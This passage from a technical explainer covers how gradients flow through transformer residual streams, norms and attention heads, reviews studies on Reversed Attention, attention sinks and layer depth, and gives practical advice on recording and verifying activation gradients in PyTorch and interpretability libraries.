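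In practice the sum is very close to zero but not exactly zero, because software adds a small constant inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero. If a researcher treats r as a constant during the backward pass, the part of the gradient that would otherwise be removed stays in, and the products may not cancel even approximately.

The rule need not hold in earlier layers. Doubling an earlier residual vector doubles its share of the final sum, while the blocks above still add outputs of their usual size. The final vector can then point in a different direction, and the loss can change. In models that normalise each block's input, the sum can be worked out exactly. The block's correction has passed through a norm, so it is perpendicular to h_in and drops out of the product:

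g_in·h_in = g_out·h_in = g_out·h_out − g_out·f

For the last block, g_out·h_out is zero, which leaves −g_out·f. Repeating the step for each earlier block shows that the sum at any layer is minus the total of gradient times output over all later blocks at that token. The sum is zero only if those products happen to cancel.

### Paths through the blocks

The gradient at the bottom of the network passes through one factor of I + J_block for each block. For two blocks, multiplying out gives

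(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁

Each term corresponds to a path the gradient can take. The identity skips both blocks, J₁ and J₂ each pass through one, and J₂J₁ passes through both. With 64 blocks there are 2⁶⁴ paths. One of them skips every block, 64 pass through a single block, and a typical one passes through about half.

Without residual connections, only the longest path would exist. If each of 64 blocks multiplied the gradient's length by 0.8, less than a millionth of it would reach the bottom, which researchers call a vanishing gradient. A factor of 1.2 would make it more than 100,000 times longer, which they call an exploding gradient. Residual connections add the shorter paths. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) found that most of the gradient in a 110-layer image-recognition network came from paths only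 10 to 34 layers deep.

The path that skips every block is sometimes called a gradient highway, as in *SiameseNorm* (2026). But this path does not guarantee a minimum gradient, as *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) notes, because gradients through the other paths can cancel its contribution. Residual connections also don't prevent the gradient from growing. If every block adds a correction one-fifth as long as the gradient and at right angles to it, the gradient's length grows by 2% per block and by a factor of 3.5 over 64 blocks.

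### Where the norm sits

The original transformer normalised the residual stream after each addition, an arrangement called post-norm. The modern arrangement, which normalises each block's input instead, is called pre-norm. The two backward steps differ in what passes through the norm:

post-norm: g_in = (I + J_f)ᵀ J_normᵀ g_out

pre-norm: g_in = g_out + J_normᵀ J_fᵀ g_out

Here J_f is the Jacobian of the attention or MLP step without its norm. In post-norm, the whole gradient passes through the norm at every block, including the part carried by the residual connection.

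*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang et al., 2020) helped explain why this made early transformers hard to train. In small translation models at the start of training, the weight gradients of post-norm MLPs were large near the output and smaller further down, while those of pre-norm MLPs were roughly even across layers. Post-norm models needed a warm-up period with very small learning rates. Without it, one German-to-English model reached a translation score of 8.45 instead of about 34. Pre-norm models trained well without warm-up.

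Researchers dispute how directly gradient size causes the instability. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) reports a rival explanation that post-norm models depend more heavily on their blocks, so a weight update changes the output more. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) also found that, at initialisation, gradients vanish only in the post-norm decoder (the half of a translation model that writes the output), not in the encoder that reads the input.

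Wang and colleagues trained a 48-layer post-norm model with about 180 million parameters and followed its gradient as it vanished. The model trained normally at a learning rate of 0.0006, but at 0.0008 it collapsed around step 2,644. The vectors at different tokens became nearly identical, and the loss rose sharply. Each post-norm block multiplies the gradient's length by at most α/r, where α is the factor by which the residual addition lengthens the gradient. During the collapse, α rose but stayed below 2.5, while r grew faster in most layers, so α/r fell below one. Within about ten steps, the gradients in early layers fell by orders of magnitude, while those in later layers changed much less. The loss of gradient in early layers explains why the model could not recover, but Wang and colleagues say they do not know what triggers the collapse at a particular step.

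*KiteNorm* (2026) derives a similar limit for LayerNorm and proposes restraining the growth of activations during training, so post-norm's weakness may be fixable.

### Gradient size in deep pre-norm models

Pre-norm gradients tend to grow as they pass down through the layers. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* predicts this at initialisation, when a block's correction points in a roughly random direction and so adds to the gradient's squared length on average. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) reports the same pattern during training, with disproportionately large gradients in shallow layers. *Closing the Loop* (2026) studies a model that runs the same 24 layers several times. In the second round, the weight gradients were about eight times larger in the first layer than in the last. With post-norm, layers 0 to 22 received gradients 5 to 16 orders of magnitude smaller than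 the final layer's.

Growth of less than 5% per block is enough to produce a factor of eight over 24 layers, so this result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that the gradient barely changes length from block to block. The two studies also measured different things, since the size of a weight gradient depends on the activations as well as on the activation gradient.

The activations grow in the other direction, from the first layer to the last, because each block adds to the residual stream and nothing shrinks it. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tracked the variance of the residual stream in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The variance grew roughly linearly with depth at initialisation, but exponentially after some training.

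*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that this growth wastes the deeper layers. A block's correction to the gradient is divided by r, so as r grows, I + J_block approaches the identity. In a 130-million-parameter model, the variance after the last layer reached 175, which corresponds to dividing by about 13. Heatmaps of the block Jacobians in LLaMA2-7B show the off-diagonal entries shrinking with depth. Sun and colleagues also removed layers one at a time from several pre-norm models and found that removing many of the deep layers caused little loss of accuracy on a multiple-choice test. In BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, removing deep layers did the most damage.

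The removal experiments are stronger evidence than the Jacobians, because the heatmaps average over tokens. Entries that are positive for some tokens and negative for others could cancel and make a block look closer to the identity than it is. A near-identity Jacobian implies that g_in and g_out are almost the same vector, so agreement between the gradients at two neighbouring deep layers may add little independent evidence about what either layer represents. It doesn't imply that the block's own weights receive little training signal, because those weights get their gradient from g_out before the backward pass divides by that block's r.

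Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the output of each norm by the square root of the layer's number. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered the final training loss from 2.69 to 2.50. They attribute the gain to better use of deep layers, and removing deep layers from their small model did become more harmful. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no improvement in depth use on its three measures, and saw some signs that the method moves computation into earlier layers. The lower loss may therefore have another cause. Evening out activation sizes also does not always help. In *SiameseNorm*, an extra norm after the embedding flattened the sizes in early layers but made predictions slightly worse.

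Extra depth can still help pre-norm models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared several designs at up to 512 layers. Post-norm training diverged from 192 layers onwards. Pre-norm models improved up to 256 layers but got worse at 512, where each design had only one run.

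## How attention sends the gradient to earlier tokens

Unlike the other components, attention passes part of the gradient at position t to every earlier position s. The gradient reaches s through the value that s supplies to each head, which the head copies to t, and through the key, which affects how much of the value the head copies.

### The backward pass of one head

Let x_t be the normalised residual-stream vector that enters attention at position t. In symbols, a head's query, key and value there are q_t = W_Q x_t, k_t = W_K x_t and v_t = W_V x_t, each d_head numbers long. Softmax turns the scores q_t·k_s, divided by √d_head, into the attention weights A(t,s), and the head adds this vector to the residual stream at t:

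W_O Σ_{s≤t} A(t,s) v_s

Let g_t be the loss gradient with respect to the residual stream at token t, just after the attention output is added. It already combines the gradients that come back through the layers above from predictions at t and later positions. Backpropagating through W_O gives W_Oᵀ g_t, the gradient with respect to the weighted sum of values. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025), a step-by-step derivation of transformer backpropagation, splits the gradient here into one branch for the values and another for the attention weights.

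On the value route, v_s enters the sum at position t with weight A(t,s), so its gradient is

∂L/∂v_s = Σ_{t≥s} A(t,s) W_Oᵀ g_t

If position t gives position s 30% of its attention in the forward pass, s receives 30% of t's gradient in the backward pass, because the backward pass uses the transpose of the same attention matrix.

The score route starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to an attention weight:

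e(t,s) = v_s·(W_Oᵀ g_t)

A positive e(t,s) means that copying more of v_s to position t would raise the loss. But the weights in a row must sum to one, so raising one score takes weight away from all the other positions. Multiplying by the softmax Jacobian accounts for this and gives the gradient with respect to the score q_t·k_s:

r(t,s) = A(t,s)·(e(t,s) − Σ_u A(t,u) e(t,u)) / √d_head

The expression in brackets compares position s with the attention-weighted average of its row. The gradients of the queries and keys follow from the dot product:

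∂L/∂q_t = Σ_{s≤t} r(t,s) k_s

∂L/∂k_s = Σ_{t≥s} r(t,s) q_t

At the head's input, the three gradients combine:

∂L/∂x_s = W_Qᵀ ∂L/∂q_s + W_Kᵀ ∂L/∂k_s + W_Vᵀ ∂L/∂v_s

The query term accounts only for how position s affects its own attention weights. The key and value terms bring in gradient from later positions. The backward pass sums these vectors over all heads, propagates the total back through the norm, and adds it to the gradient g_s from the residual connection.

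Many current models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position before taking dot products. The formula for r stays the same, and the backward pass undoes the rotation when it computes the gradients of q and k.

### Which scores receive a gradient

Suppose position t attends to two tokens with weights A = (0.7, 0.3), and e = (1, −1), so copying more from the first token would raise the loss and copying more from the second would lower it. The weighted average of e is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Before the division by √d_head, the score gradients are

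r = (0.7 × 0.6, 0.3 × (−1.4)) = (0.42, −0.42)

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so it lowers the first score and raises the second. The query's gradient is 0.42·(k₁ − k₂), so a descent step moves the query away from the first key and towards the second.

Each row of r sums to zero, as the entries of p − y do at the output. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row has a single entry, which must be zero. Its query therefore receives no gradient.

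With two tokens, the first score's gradient simplifies to A₁A₂(e₁ − e₂). If the head had weights of 0.999 and 0.001 instead, the same e would give score gradients of only ±0.002. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the wrong token therefore gets almost no correction through its scores. The gradient at the output, p − y, by contrast, stays large when the model is confidently wrong.

The factor A(t,s) also makes gradients small for useful tokens that get little attention. If we add a third token with weight 0.001 and e = −10, shrinking the other two weights slightly to make room, copying from it would help ten times as much as copying from the second. But its score gradient is about −0.010, compared with −0.417 for the second, and it receives only a thousandth of the gradient on the value route. The derivative e(t,s) does not contain the factor A(t,s), so it is better for checking whether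 a token with little attention would have helped.

### Reversed Attention

Katz and Wolf (2024), in *Reversed Attention*, propose reading the numbers r(t,s) as a map that, like ordinary attention, has a row and a column for each token and zeros above the diagonal. Multiplying the Reversed Attention map by the keys produces the query gradients, just as multiplying the ordinary attention map by the values produces the head's output.

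In their first example, they gave GPT2-small the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of" and computed the loss for the target "tomato". They then looked at a late-layer head whose Reversed Attention map had one of the largest norms. Its forward attention went mostly to the first token, a line break. Its Reversed Attention was concentrated in the row for "of", at the column for "tomato". When they changed the target to "cherry", the large entry moved to the column for "Cherry".

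The second example used the larger GPT2-xl, which has 1,200 heads, and the prompt "I like Italy and France. I visited the city of". One head had a negative entry at "France" and a positive one at "Italy" when the target was "Paris", and the signs reversed when the target was "Rome". The forward attention stayed the same because the prompt had not changed, so the map depends on the target as well as the prompt. It shows how training would change the head, but Katz and Wolf caution that it does not necessarily explain what the head normally does.

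The paper's main text says that positive entries move a query and key towards each other, but a figure caption says that negative entries do. The formula supports the caption, because r(t,s) is a derivative of the loss and gradient descent subtracts it, so a negative entry means that training would raise the score. The "Paris" example also supports the caption, since the negative entry is at "France". *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the same formula and reaches the same conclusion about the sign.

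### Ranking heads by their maps

Katz and Wolf also tested whether heads with large Reversed Attention maps matter most for the model's answers. They switched off all attention heads, then switched them back on in order of map size, averaged over 25 examples. A good ranking restores accuracy early, so they scored each ranking by the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of heads restored. They compared the Reversed Attention ranking with random order, a ranking by the size of the forward attention map, and a ranking from causal mediation, which alters one head at a time and measures the effect on the output. The 21 tasks were short, templated questions, and most prompts included a few worked examples. The table shows some of the GPT2-xl results.

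| Task | Worked examples | Reversed Attention | Causal mediation | Forward attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 1 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Antonyms | 5 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Middle word of three | 1 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Middle word of three | 5 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Capital of a country | 1 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Capital of a country | 5 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

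Reversed Attention usually did better than causal mediation when the model could already do the task, and often did worse when it could not. It also takes much less compute, because it needs one forward and one backward pass per example, whereas causal mediation needs a forward pass for every head.

Some simple rankings also do well in the full results, which makes Reversed Attention's advantage look less impressive. On antonyms with five examples, switching heads on from the last layer to the first scored 0.24 in GPT2-xl, close to causal mediation's 0.27. The forward-attention ranking improved from 0.05 to 0.15 when Katz and Wolf reversed it to start with the heads that had the smallest maps. In Llama2-7B, the reversed forward-attention ranking scored 0.58 on capitals with five examples, slightly above Reversed Attention's 0.56. On antonyms, it scored 0.29, below Reversed Attention's 0.34.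 Causal mediation did worse than random order on both tasks.

A likely reason is that a forward attention map is largest when each row puts all its weight on one token. Such a row has length 1, while one spread evenly over ten tokens has length 0.32. Many heads put nearly all their weight on the first token when they aren't doing anything useful, so ranking heads by the size of their forward maps puts idle heads at the top. Reversed Attention avoids this problem, but in Llama2-7B a researcher could avoid most of it without computing gradients.

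Katz and Wolf acknowledge that other gradient-based methods might do as well or better, but they tested none. One alternative is to multiply each attention weight by the gradient with respect to it. *WISH* (2026), a study of image-and-text models, uses maps of these products as baselines. For the gradient of the loss, the product is A(t,s)·e(t,s), which is r(t,s) without subtracting the row average or scaling. In the two-token example, it gives (0.7, −0.3) instead of (0.42, −0.42).

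Attribution patching, another alternative to Reversed Attention, uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a head's output. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared these estimates with actual replacements in Llama-3.1-70B and found that the two methods agreed on 90–95% of the top heads. This is a more direct check than Katz and Wolf's, on a model ten times larger than any of theirs. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes gradient rankings as a practical first step that researchers usually follow with interventions. Reversed Attention seems best used as such a first step.

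### Attention patching

If Reversed Attention shows how a head's attention should change, adding that change to the head's attention might improve the model's answers without training. Katz and Wolf call this attention patching. They computed Reversed Attention maps for 25 examples with known answers, averaged them for each head, multiplied the average by −30, and added the result to the head's attention weights on new prompts. The negative factor raises attention where r is negative, which again confirms the sign of r.

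With one worked example in the prompt, adding Reversed Attention raised GPT2-xl's accuracy on antonyms from 0.18 to 0.56. Adding averaged forward attention instead raised it to 0.43, so part of the gain may come from making attention more typical of the task. The gap was larger in other tests, such as capitalising a word with no worked examples, where Reversed Attention raised accuracy from 0 to 0.94 and forward attention left it at 0.

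To first order, subtracting a small multiple of r from the weights cannot raise the loss on the texts used to compute r, because the change in loss is proportional to minus the variance of e within the row. But a factor of −30 makes the step large. GPT2-xl's heads are 64 numbers wide, so in the two-token example r is (0.0525, −0.0525) after scaling, and the patch would change the weights from (0.7, 0.3) to (−0.875, 1.875). These still sum to one, because each row of r sums to zero, but softmax cannot produce weights below zero or above one.

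The patch also works only when every prompt has the same length and format, because it adds the same numbers at the same positions each time. It can direct a head to the right position but does not contain the answer, which may explain why it worked so well when the answer was in the prompt. Without worked examples, accuracy at picking the middle of three words rose from 0.46 to 1.00, while accuracy on antonyms rose only from 0 to 0.08. In OPT-1.3B, accuracy on English-to-French translation never rose above 0.04. Katz and Wolf present the method as evidence that the maps are meaningful and note that ordinary gradient descent works better.

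### Attention sinks in the backward pass

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that draws a large share of attention regardless of its content. Through the value route, it also collects gradients from the tokens that attend to it. Suppose 1,000 later tokens each give the first token half their attention, and each has a gradient of length 1 at the weighted sum. The first token's value then receives a gradient of length 500 if those gradients all point the same way, or about 15.8 if they are all at right angles to one another. If only one later token gave it half its attention, the length would be 0.5.

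Chen and colleagues call this a gradient sink. They measured the gradient at the normalised input to attention in models including Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times as long as the average over the next 31 tokens. They combined the gradients from a batch of texts before measuring their length, so part of the gap may arise because gradients at other positions cancelled across texts.

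They also separated the gradient into its query, key and value parts in a billion-parameter model they had trained. At the first token, the value gradient had the largest spike, the key gradient had a smaller one, and the query gradient was exactly zero, as the formulas require.

A sink can have a large gradient while carrying little information. Sinks tend to have unusually short value vectors, so heads copy little from them. But the gradient with respect to a sink's value vector v_s depends only on the attention weights and the later tokens' gradients, not on v_s itself. It is large because anything added to v_s would reach many later positions at once.

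The same head can have an almost blank Reversed Attention map. If a head gives 95% of its attention to a sink with a value near zero, and the other token has e = −1, then r is about (0.048, −0.048) before scaling, with entries a ninth the size of those in the first example. Katz and Wolf show a head like this in OPT-350m. It attended only to the first token and its map looked empty, so they concluded that training would barely update it. That conclusion holds for the head's query and key matrices, but not necessarily for its value matrix, which receives its gradient by the other route.

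Weakening the value route shrinks gradient sinks without removing attention sinks. Chen and colleagues tested a version of their 0.3-billion-parameter model that scales down short value vectors and the gradients they receive. The first token's ratio fell from about 40 to 5.6, but the heads still attended to that token as strongly as before.

Some recent models, including Qwen3-Next, get a similar effect by multiplying each head's output by a learned gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) point out in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that the gate also multiplies the gradient on its way back to the values. They trained two models with the 410-million-parameter Pythia design. Without gates, the first token's value gradient was 25.4 times the average of the others, and with gates it was 5.67 times.

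The gated model also gave the first token less than a sixth as much attention, so that comparison alone doesn't show that the gate blocks gradients. To isolate the gate's effect, Kim and colleagues took a larger gated model, kept its attention weights and incoming gradients fixed, and recomputed the first token's value gradient without the gate. The gradient was much shorter with the gate than without it in every layer, so the gate reduces it directly.

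### Does the gradient create the sinks?

Agarwal and colleagues describe how the two routes can reinforce each other during training. If a token's value helps position t more than average, gradient descent raises the token's score. The token then receives a larger share of t's gradient on the value route, which changes its value to help t even more, raising its score again. Their derivation assumes each value can change independently. In a real transformer, the values at all positions come from the same weights, so a change that helps one position may hurt another.

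In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) prove what the loop leads to in a simplified model. The model has one row of attention scores and one set of values, both trained directly, and a loss that rewards an output in a fixed direction. Attention starts out uniform, and many attention patterns could reach a low loss. With the logistic loss, a two-class version of cross-entropy, all the attention ends up on the token whose value was slightly better at the start. With a squared-error loss, the gradient fades sooner and attention concentrates only partly. They did not see this effect when they replaced softmax with a sigmoid or ReLU applied to each score separately, whose gradients don't subtract a row average.

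If every position prefers the same token, that token becomes an attention sink. The proof relies on the gradient keeping a fixed direction, which may not happen in a transformer. Consistent with the proof, though, Varre and colleagues found that in two 7-billion-parameter language models with matched training, the softmax model's heads concentrated their attention much more than the sigmoid model's.

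*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) concludes that sinks come from the requirement that attention weights sum to one, not from training dynamics. It proves that on certain tasks where the model has to react to a trigger token, a softmax model can reach a low loss only by attending to a sink at all other positions. In its experiments, a softmax model put nearly all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position, while a ReLU model did about equally well without a sink.

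The ReLU experiment doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because Varre and colleagues also predict no sink with ReLU. A better test is a task that a model can solve with any attention pattern, such as the one Varre and colleagues built, in which every token in a text reveals the correct label. They could often reverse the prediction of a small softmax model with one layer and one head by changing a single token, as they would expect if the head relied on very few tokens. The effect faded as they added heads and layers. So training can concentrate attention even when the task does not require it. On trigger tasks, however, a softmax model needs a sink regardless of how it is trained. Neither result shows how much each cause contributes to the sinks in large language models.

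## Recording activation gradients and checking them

An ordinary backward pass already computes all the gradients described so far, then discards most of them. To keep them, a researcher has to choose the activations before the backward pass starts. This pseudocode records the gradient at every residual-stream vector:

```
turn off gradients for all weights
turn off dropout and other training-only behaviour

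h[0] = embed(tokens)
mark h[0] as needing a gradient
for layer = 1 to N:
    h[layer] = run_layer(layer, h[layer-1])   # keep the original, not a copy

target = sum of the losses at all real (non-padding) tokens
g = gradients of target with respect to h[0], ..., h[N]

for each layer, text and token:
    store g[layer][text, token]
```

Most researchers record activation gradients in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* explains that the library records each operation of the forward pass in a graph and follows the graph in reverse to compute gradients. The code has to keep the same tensors (arrays) that the model uses. A copy contains the same numbers, but it gets no gradient because the loss doesn't depend on it.

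If every weight is frozen and nothing else needs a gradient, PyTorch records no graph and the backward pass stops with an error. Marking the embeddings as requiring gradients prevents this. A researcher who only needs the upper layers can mark a later vector instead, and PyTorch will then record nothing below it. Gradients can still be recorded in evaluation mode, which turns off dropout (the random zeroing of activations during training), but not in no-grad mode or inference mode.

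### Tools in PyTorch

By default, PyTorch saves gradients only for "leaf" tensors such as weights. Silver, in *Understanding requires_grad, retain_grad, Leaf, and Non-leaf Tensors*, shows that an activation's `.grad` field is therefore empty after the backward pass. There are four common ways to get the gradient anyway:

| Tool | What it does | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| `h.retain_grad()` | Saves the gradient in `h.grad` | Call it before the backward pass |
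| `h.register_hook(f)` | Calls the function `f` with the gradient when PyTorch computes it | If `f` returns a tensor, this replaces the gradient |
| `module.register_full_backward_hook(f)` | Gives `f` the gradients at a module's inputs and outputs | The input gradient covers only the path through that module |
| `torch.autograd.grad(target, [h])` | Returns the gradients directly | If `target` has several entries, they need weights, and weights of one give the gradient of their sum |

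A module's input gradient can differ greatly from the gradient at the residual stream. In the earlier example of an MLP with one neuron, the full gradient at x was (−0.712, 1.152). A module hook on the MLP would return only the neuron's contribution, (0.288, 0.576), because the rest of the gradient bypasses the MLP. A tensor hook on x returns the full gradient.

Older code may use `register_backward_hook` instead of `register_full_backward_hook`. *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, explains that these deprecated hooks often return the wrong quantity. They attach to the operation that produced the module's output, so if the module has several operations, the gradient reported for its input can be the gradient with respect to an intermediate value.

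PyTorch normally frees the graph after one backward pass, so computing gradients for a second target requires `retain_graph=True` in the first call. For many targets, `torch.autograd.grad` has an experimental option that computes a batch of vector-Jacobian products in one call, which is useful for building a full Jacobian.

### Interpretability libraries

TransformerLens names each activation, so a researcher doesn't have to find the right line in the model's code. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* lists two naming schemes. The residual stream after block 5 is `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` in the older interface and `blocks.5.hook_out` in the newer one, TransformerBridge.

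The simplest method is to call `run_with_cache` with `incl_bwd=True`, which runs the forward and backward passes and saves the activations and gradients. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module*, the model's output must be a single number with this option, such as its built-in loss, and custom losses don't work. To get gradients of a logit difference, the researcher has to add backward hooks and run the backward pass separately.

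The function `run_with_hooks` accepts backward hooks but runs only the forward pass, and by default it removes all hooks when it finishes. To keep them for the backward pass, the researcher must set `reset_hooks_end=False`. The gradient example in *The Hook System* omits this setting, so anyone who copies it and then runs a backward pass will get unmodified gradients and no error message.

The nnsight library runs the researcher's own code inside the model's forward pass. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices*, a guide from the research service that hosts large models for use with nnsight, opens the backward pass as a block of code and reads gradients inside it:

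```
with model.trace("My tailor is rich"):
    h = model.layers_output[1]
    logits = model.output.logits
    with logits.sum().backward():
        g = h.grad.save()
```

NNsight's guide tells users to read activations from the first layer to the last and gradients from the last to the first.

Both guides use the sum of all logits as the target. This keeps the examples short, but the sum is a poor measurement. In the three-token model, its gradient is (0, 1) at every hidden state, whichever token is correct. The sum is also sensitive to the common logit shift described earlier.

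For Flax, a library for the JAX framework, *Extracting intermediate values* recommends a method called `perturb`, which adds a vector of zeros to the activation. The gradient with respect to that vector is the activation gradient, as in the definition L(h + v) with v = 0.

### Time and memory

Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. For each multiplication by a weight matrix, the backward pass does two of similar size, one for the activation gradient and one for the weight gradient. If the weights are frozen, it can skip the second and take roughly as much computation as a forward pass.

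Leaving weight gradients on also takes a lot of memory. In a model with 8 billion parameters, they occupy 16 GB at two bytes per number. For the earlier example of 1,000 tokens and 131 million residual-stream numbers, the recorded activation gradients occupy only 0.26 GB.

The graph takes more memory than the recorded gradients because it also holds values from inside the attention and MLP steps. An MLP's hidden layer is often about four times as wide as the residual stream. PyTorch lets users move these saved values to disk until the backward pass needs them. A hook can also reduce storage by computing a norm or projection immediately and discarding the full gradient.

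### Mistakes that change the meaning

A recording can contain correct derivatives of the wrong quantity, and most of the following mistakes produce no error message.

**Mean or summed loss.** Averaging the loss over 8,000 predictions makes every gradient 8,000 times smaller than summing it does. The directions are the same, but norms are no longer comparable between batches with different numbers of predictions. With a summed loss, each text's gradients don't depend on what else is in the batch.

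**Padding.** Software pads shorter texts with filler tokens so that all texts in a batch have equal length. If the loss includes these tokens, activations at real tokens receive gradients for predicting filler. If the loss correctly excludes them and the filler comes after the text, gradients at the filler positions are zero. Averaging over all positions then makes the mean gradient norm too low, by 40% if 40% of positions are padding.

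**Shared tensors.** If a model uses one tensor several times, the tensor's gradient is the sum of the gradients from each use. In many current models, several query heads share one key, so the key's gradient sums the contributions from all of those heads. If a researcher adds the same vector at every position, that vector's gradient is the sum over positions and texts.

**Before or after a norm.** Backpropagating through a norm changes the gradient's direction and length, so a researcher should note which side of the norm a recording comes from. In TransformerLens, `ln_final.hook_normalized` is after the final norm, and the last block's `hook_resid_post` is before it.

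**In-place operations.** An in-place operation overwrites a tensor instead of creating a new one. PyTorch raises an error if this destroys a value that the backward pass needs, but a hook can still record the gradient for the wrong version of the tensor. *Autograd mechanics* gives an example that computes sin(1) and then replaces it with its cosine. If the target is the final value, a hook registered after the replacement receives a gradient of 1, while a hook registered before it receives −0.746, the derivative with respect to the old value. Similarly, in a model that adds a block's output to the residual stream in place, a hook registered before the addition receives the gradient with respect to the stream before the block instead of after it.

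**Fused attention.** Fast attention software such as FlashAttention processes the scores in small blocks and never stores the full map, so hooks can't reach it. A researcher can switch to a slower implementation that stores the map, but with 32 layers of 32 heads, the maps for 1,000 tokens would have about a billion entries. The researcher can instead record the queries, keys, values and the gradient at each head's output, then compute the score gradients r(t,s) from the formula, one head at a time.

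**Low precision.** The smallest positive number in the 16-bit format float16 is about 0.00000006. In the three-token model, the confident prediction at h = (5, 0) had gradient entries of about 0.007. Averaging the loss over 8,000 predictions shrinks them to about 14 times that minimum, and entries 30 times smaller would round to zero. Multiplying the loss by a large constant before the backward pass avoids this. The gradients are then divided by the same constant in a more precise format. The bfloat16 format covers a much wider range but keeps only two or three significant digits.

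### Raising an activation or enlarging it

In a PyTorch forum question, *About the sign of gradients from token probability w.r.t. intermediate activations*, Xin described differentiating a token's probability with respect to MLP activations, then changing the activations by hand to check the gradients. Xin was puzzled that the effect on the probability seemed to depend on the sign of the activation, not just the sign of the gradient.

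K. Frank replied that the activation's sign has no special role. The gradient predicts the effect of adding a small number to the activation, whatever its current value. Xin didn't specify how the changes were made, but scaling the activations would explain the result. Suppose an activation is −2 and the gradient of the probability is 0.05. Adding 0.1 brings the activation to −1.9 and raises the probability by about 0.005. Scaling it up by 5% instead brings it to −2.1 and lowers the probability by the same amount. For an activation of +2 with the same gradient, both changes would raise the probability. Whether scaling up raises or lowers the probability depends on the sign of gradient times activation, a product that many importance methods use.

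Frank also noted that the code differentiated the sum of all entries in `probs`. This works if `probs` contains only the probability of a single token at a single position. If it contained the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, they would always sum to one, and the gradient would be zero apart from rounding error.

### Testing a gradient with finite differences

Frank's suggested test is to change the activation slightly and compare the result with the gradient's prediction. For a whole vector, one can choose a random direction v of length one, add a small multiple ε of it to h(ℓ,t), and rerun the layers above. The measured slope should be close to g·v:

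[L(h + εv) − L(h)] / ε ≈ g·v

The error of this one-sided difference is roughly proportional to ε, because the loss is curved. Frank recommends a central difference, which takes half a step in each direction and so cancels the effect of the second derivative:

[L(h + εv/2) − L(h − εv/2)] / ε ≈ g·v

Its error is proportional to ε². The table shows both for the three-token model at h = (0, 1), with v = (0.6, 0.8). The gradient predicts a slope of −0.13911.

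| ε | One-sided difference | Error | Central difference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0208 | 0.118 | −0.1485 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | −0.1240 | 0.015 | −0.1392 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | −0.1376 | 0.0015 | −0.13911 | 0.000001 |

If the step is too small, the two losses are so similar that rounding errors dominate their difference. With 32-bit numbers, each loss in this example has a rounding error of up to 0.00000006. At ε = 0.000001, the estimated slope could therefore be off by 0.12, almost as much as the slope itself. In bfloat16, rounding the two losses would give a wrong slope of −0.78 even at ε = 0.01. Frank recommends using 64-bit numbers and trying several step sizes. As ε shrinks, the estimate should settle near g·v and then become noisy. PyTorch's *Automatic differentiation package* (2016) includes `gradcheck`, a function that automates such comparisons.

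In a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, the gradient's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of the gradient's length, so the change in loss is small and numerical precision matters even more. A step along the recorded gradient changes the loss more, but it can miss errors at right angles to that gradient, so several random directions are a better test.

This check can reveal a hook on the wrong tensor, a wrong token position or active dropout. A badly chosen target, such as a loss that wrongly includes padding, will still pass because both sides of the comparison use it.

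A simpler check is to take a small step −ηg against the gradient and confirm that the loss falls by about η‖g‖², as it did for the short step in the three-token example. A decrease alone is not enough, because any short enough step less than 90 degrees from the true descent direction will lower the loss.

Causal attention allows another check that needs no extra forward passes. If the target is the prediction at position t, the gradient at every later token must be exactly zero. Nonzero values there mean that the target includes other predictions or that the positions are misaligned.

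### Comparing gradients across layers and texts

A useful first plot shows the gradient norm on a logarithmic scale, in a grid with one row per layer and one column per token. Vanishing gradients and attention sinks are easy to see in it. Silver's *Visualizing Gradients* uses a simpler plot of the mean absolute gradient at each depth in two small image classifiers. The gradients quickly fell to zero in the middle layers of the version without batch normalisation. But the plot combines outputs from linear layers, norms and sigmoids, whose scales differ, so it can't show which of them matters most.

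Raw gradient norms have the same problem in transformers, because they partly reflect how long the activations are. Suppose the residual vector has length 10 at layer 5 and length 200 at layer 25, and the gradients have lengths 0.1 and 0.005. The first gradient is 20 times longer, but changing the activation by 1% of its length can change the loss by at most about 0.01 at either layer.

Multiplying the two lengths, ‖g‖·‖h‖, corrects for this, but it overstates sensitivity when much of the activation is constant, as with the enormous first-token activations described earlier. One can instead multiply each coordinate of the gradient by the standard deviation of the same activation coordinate across texts, which measures sensitivity to changes of a typical size.

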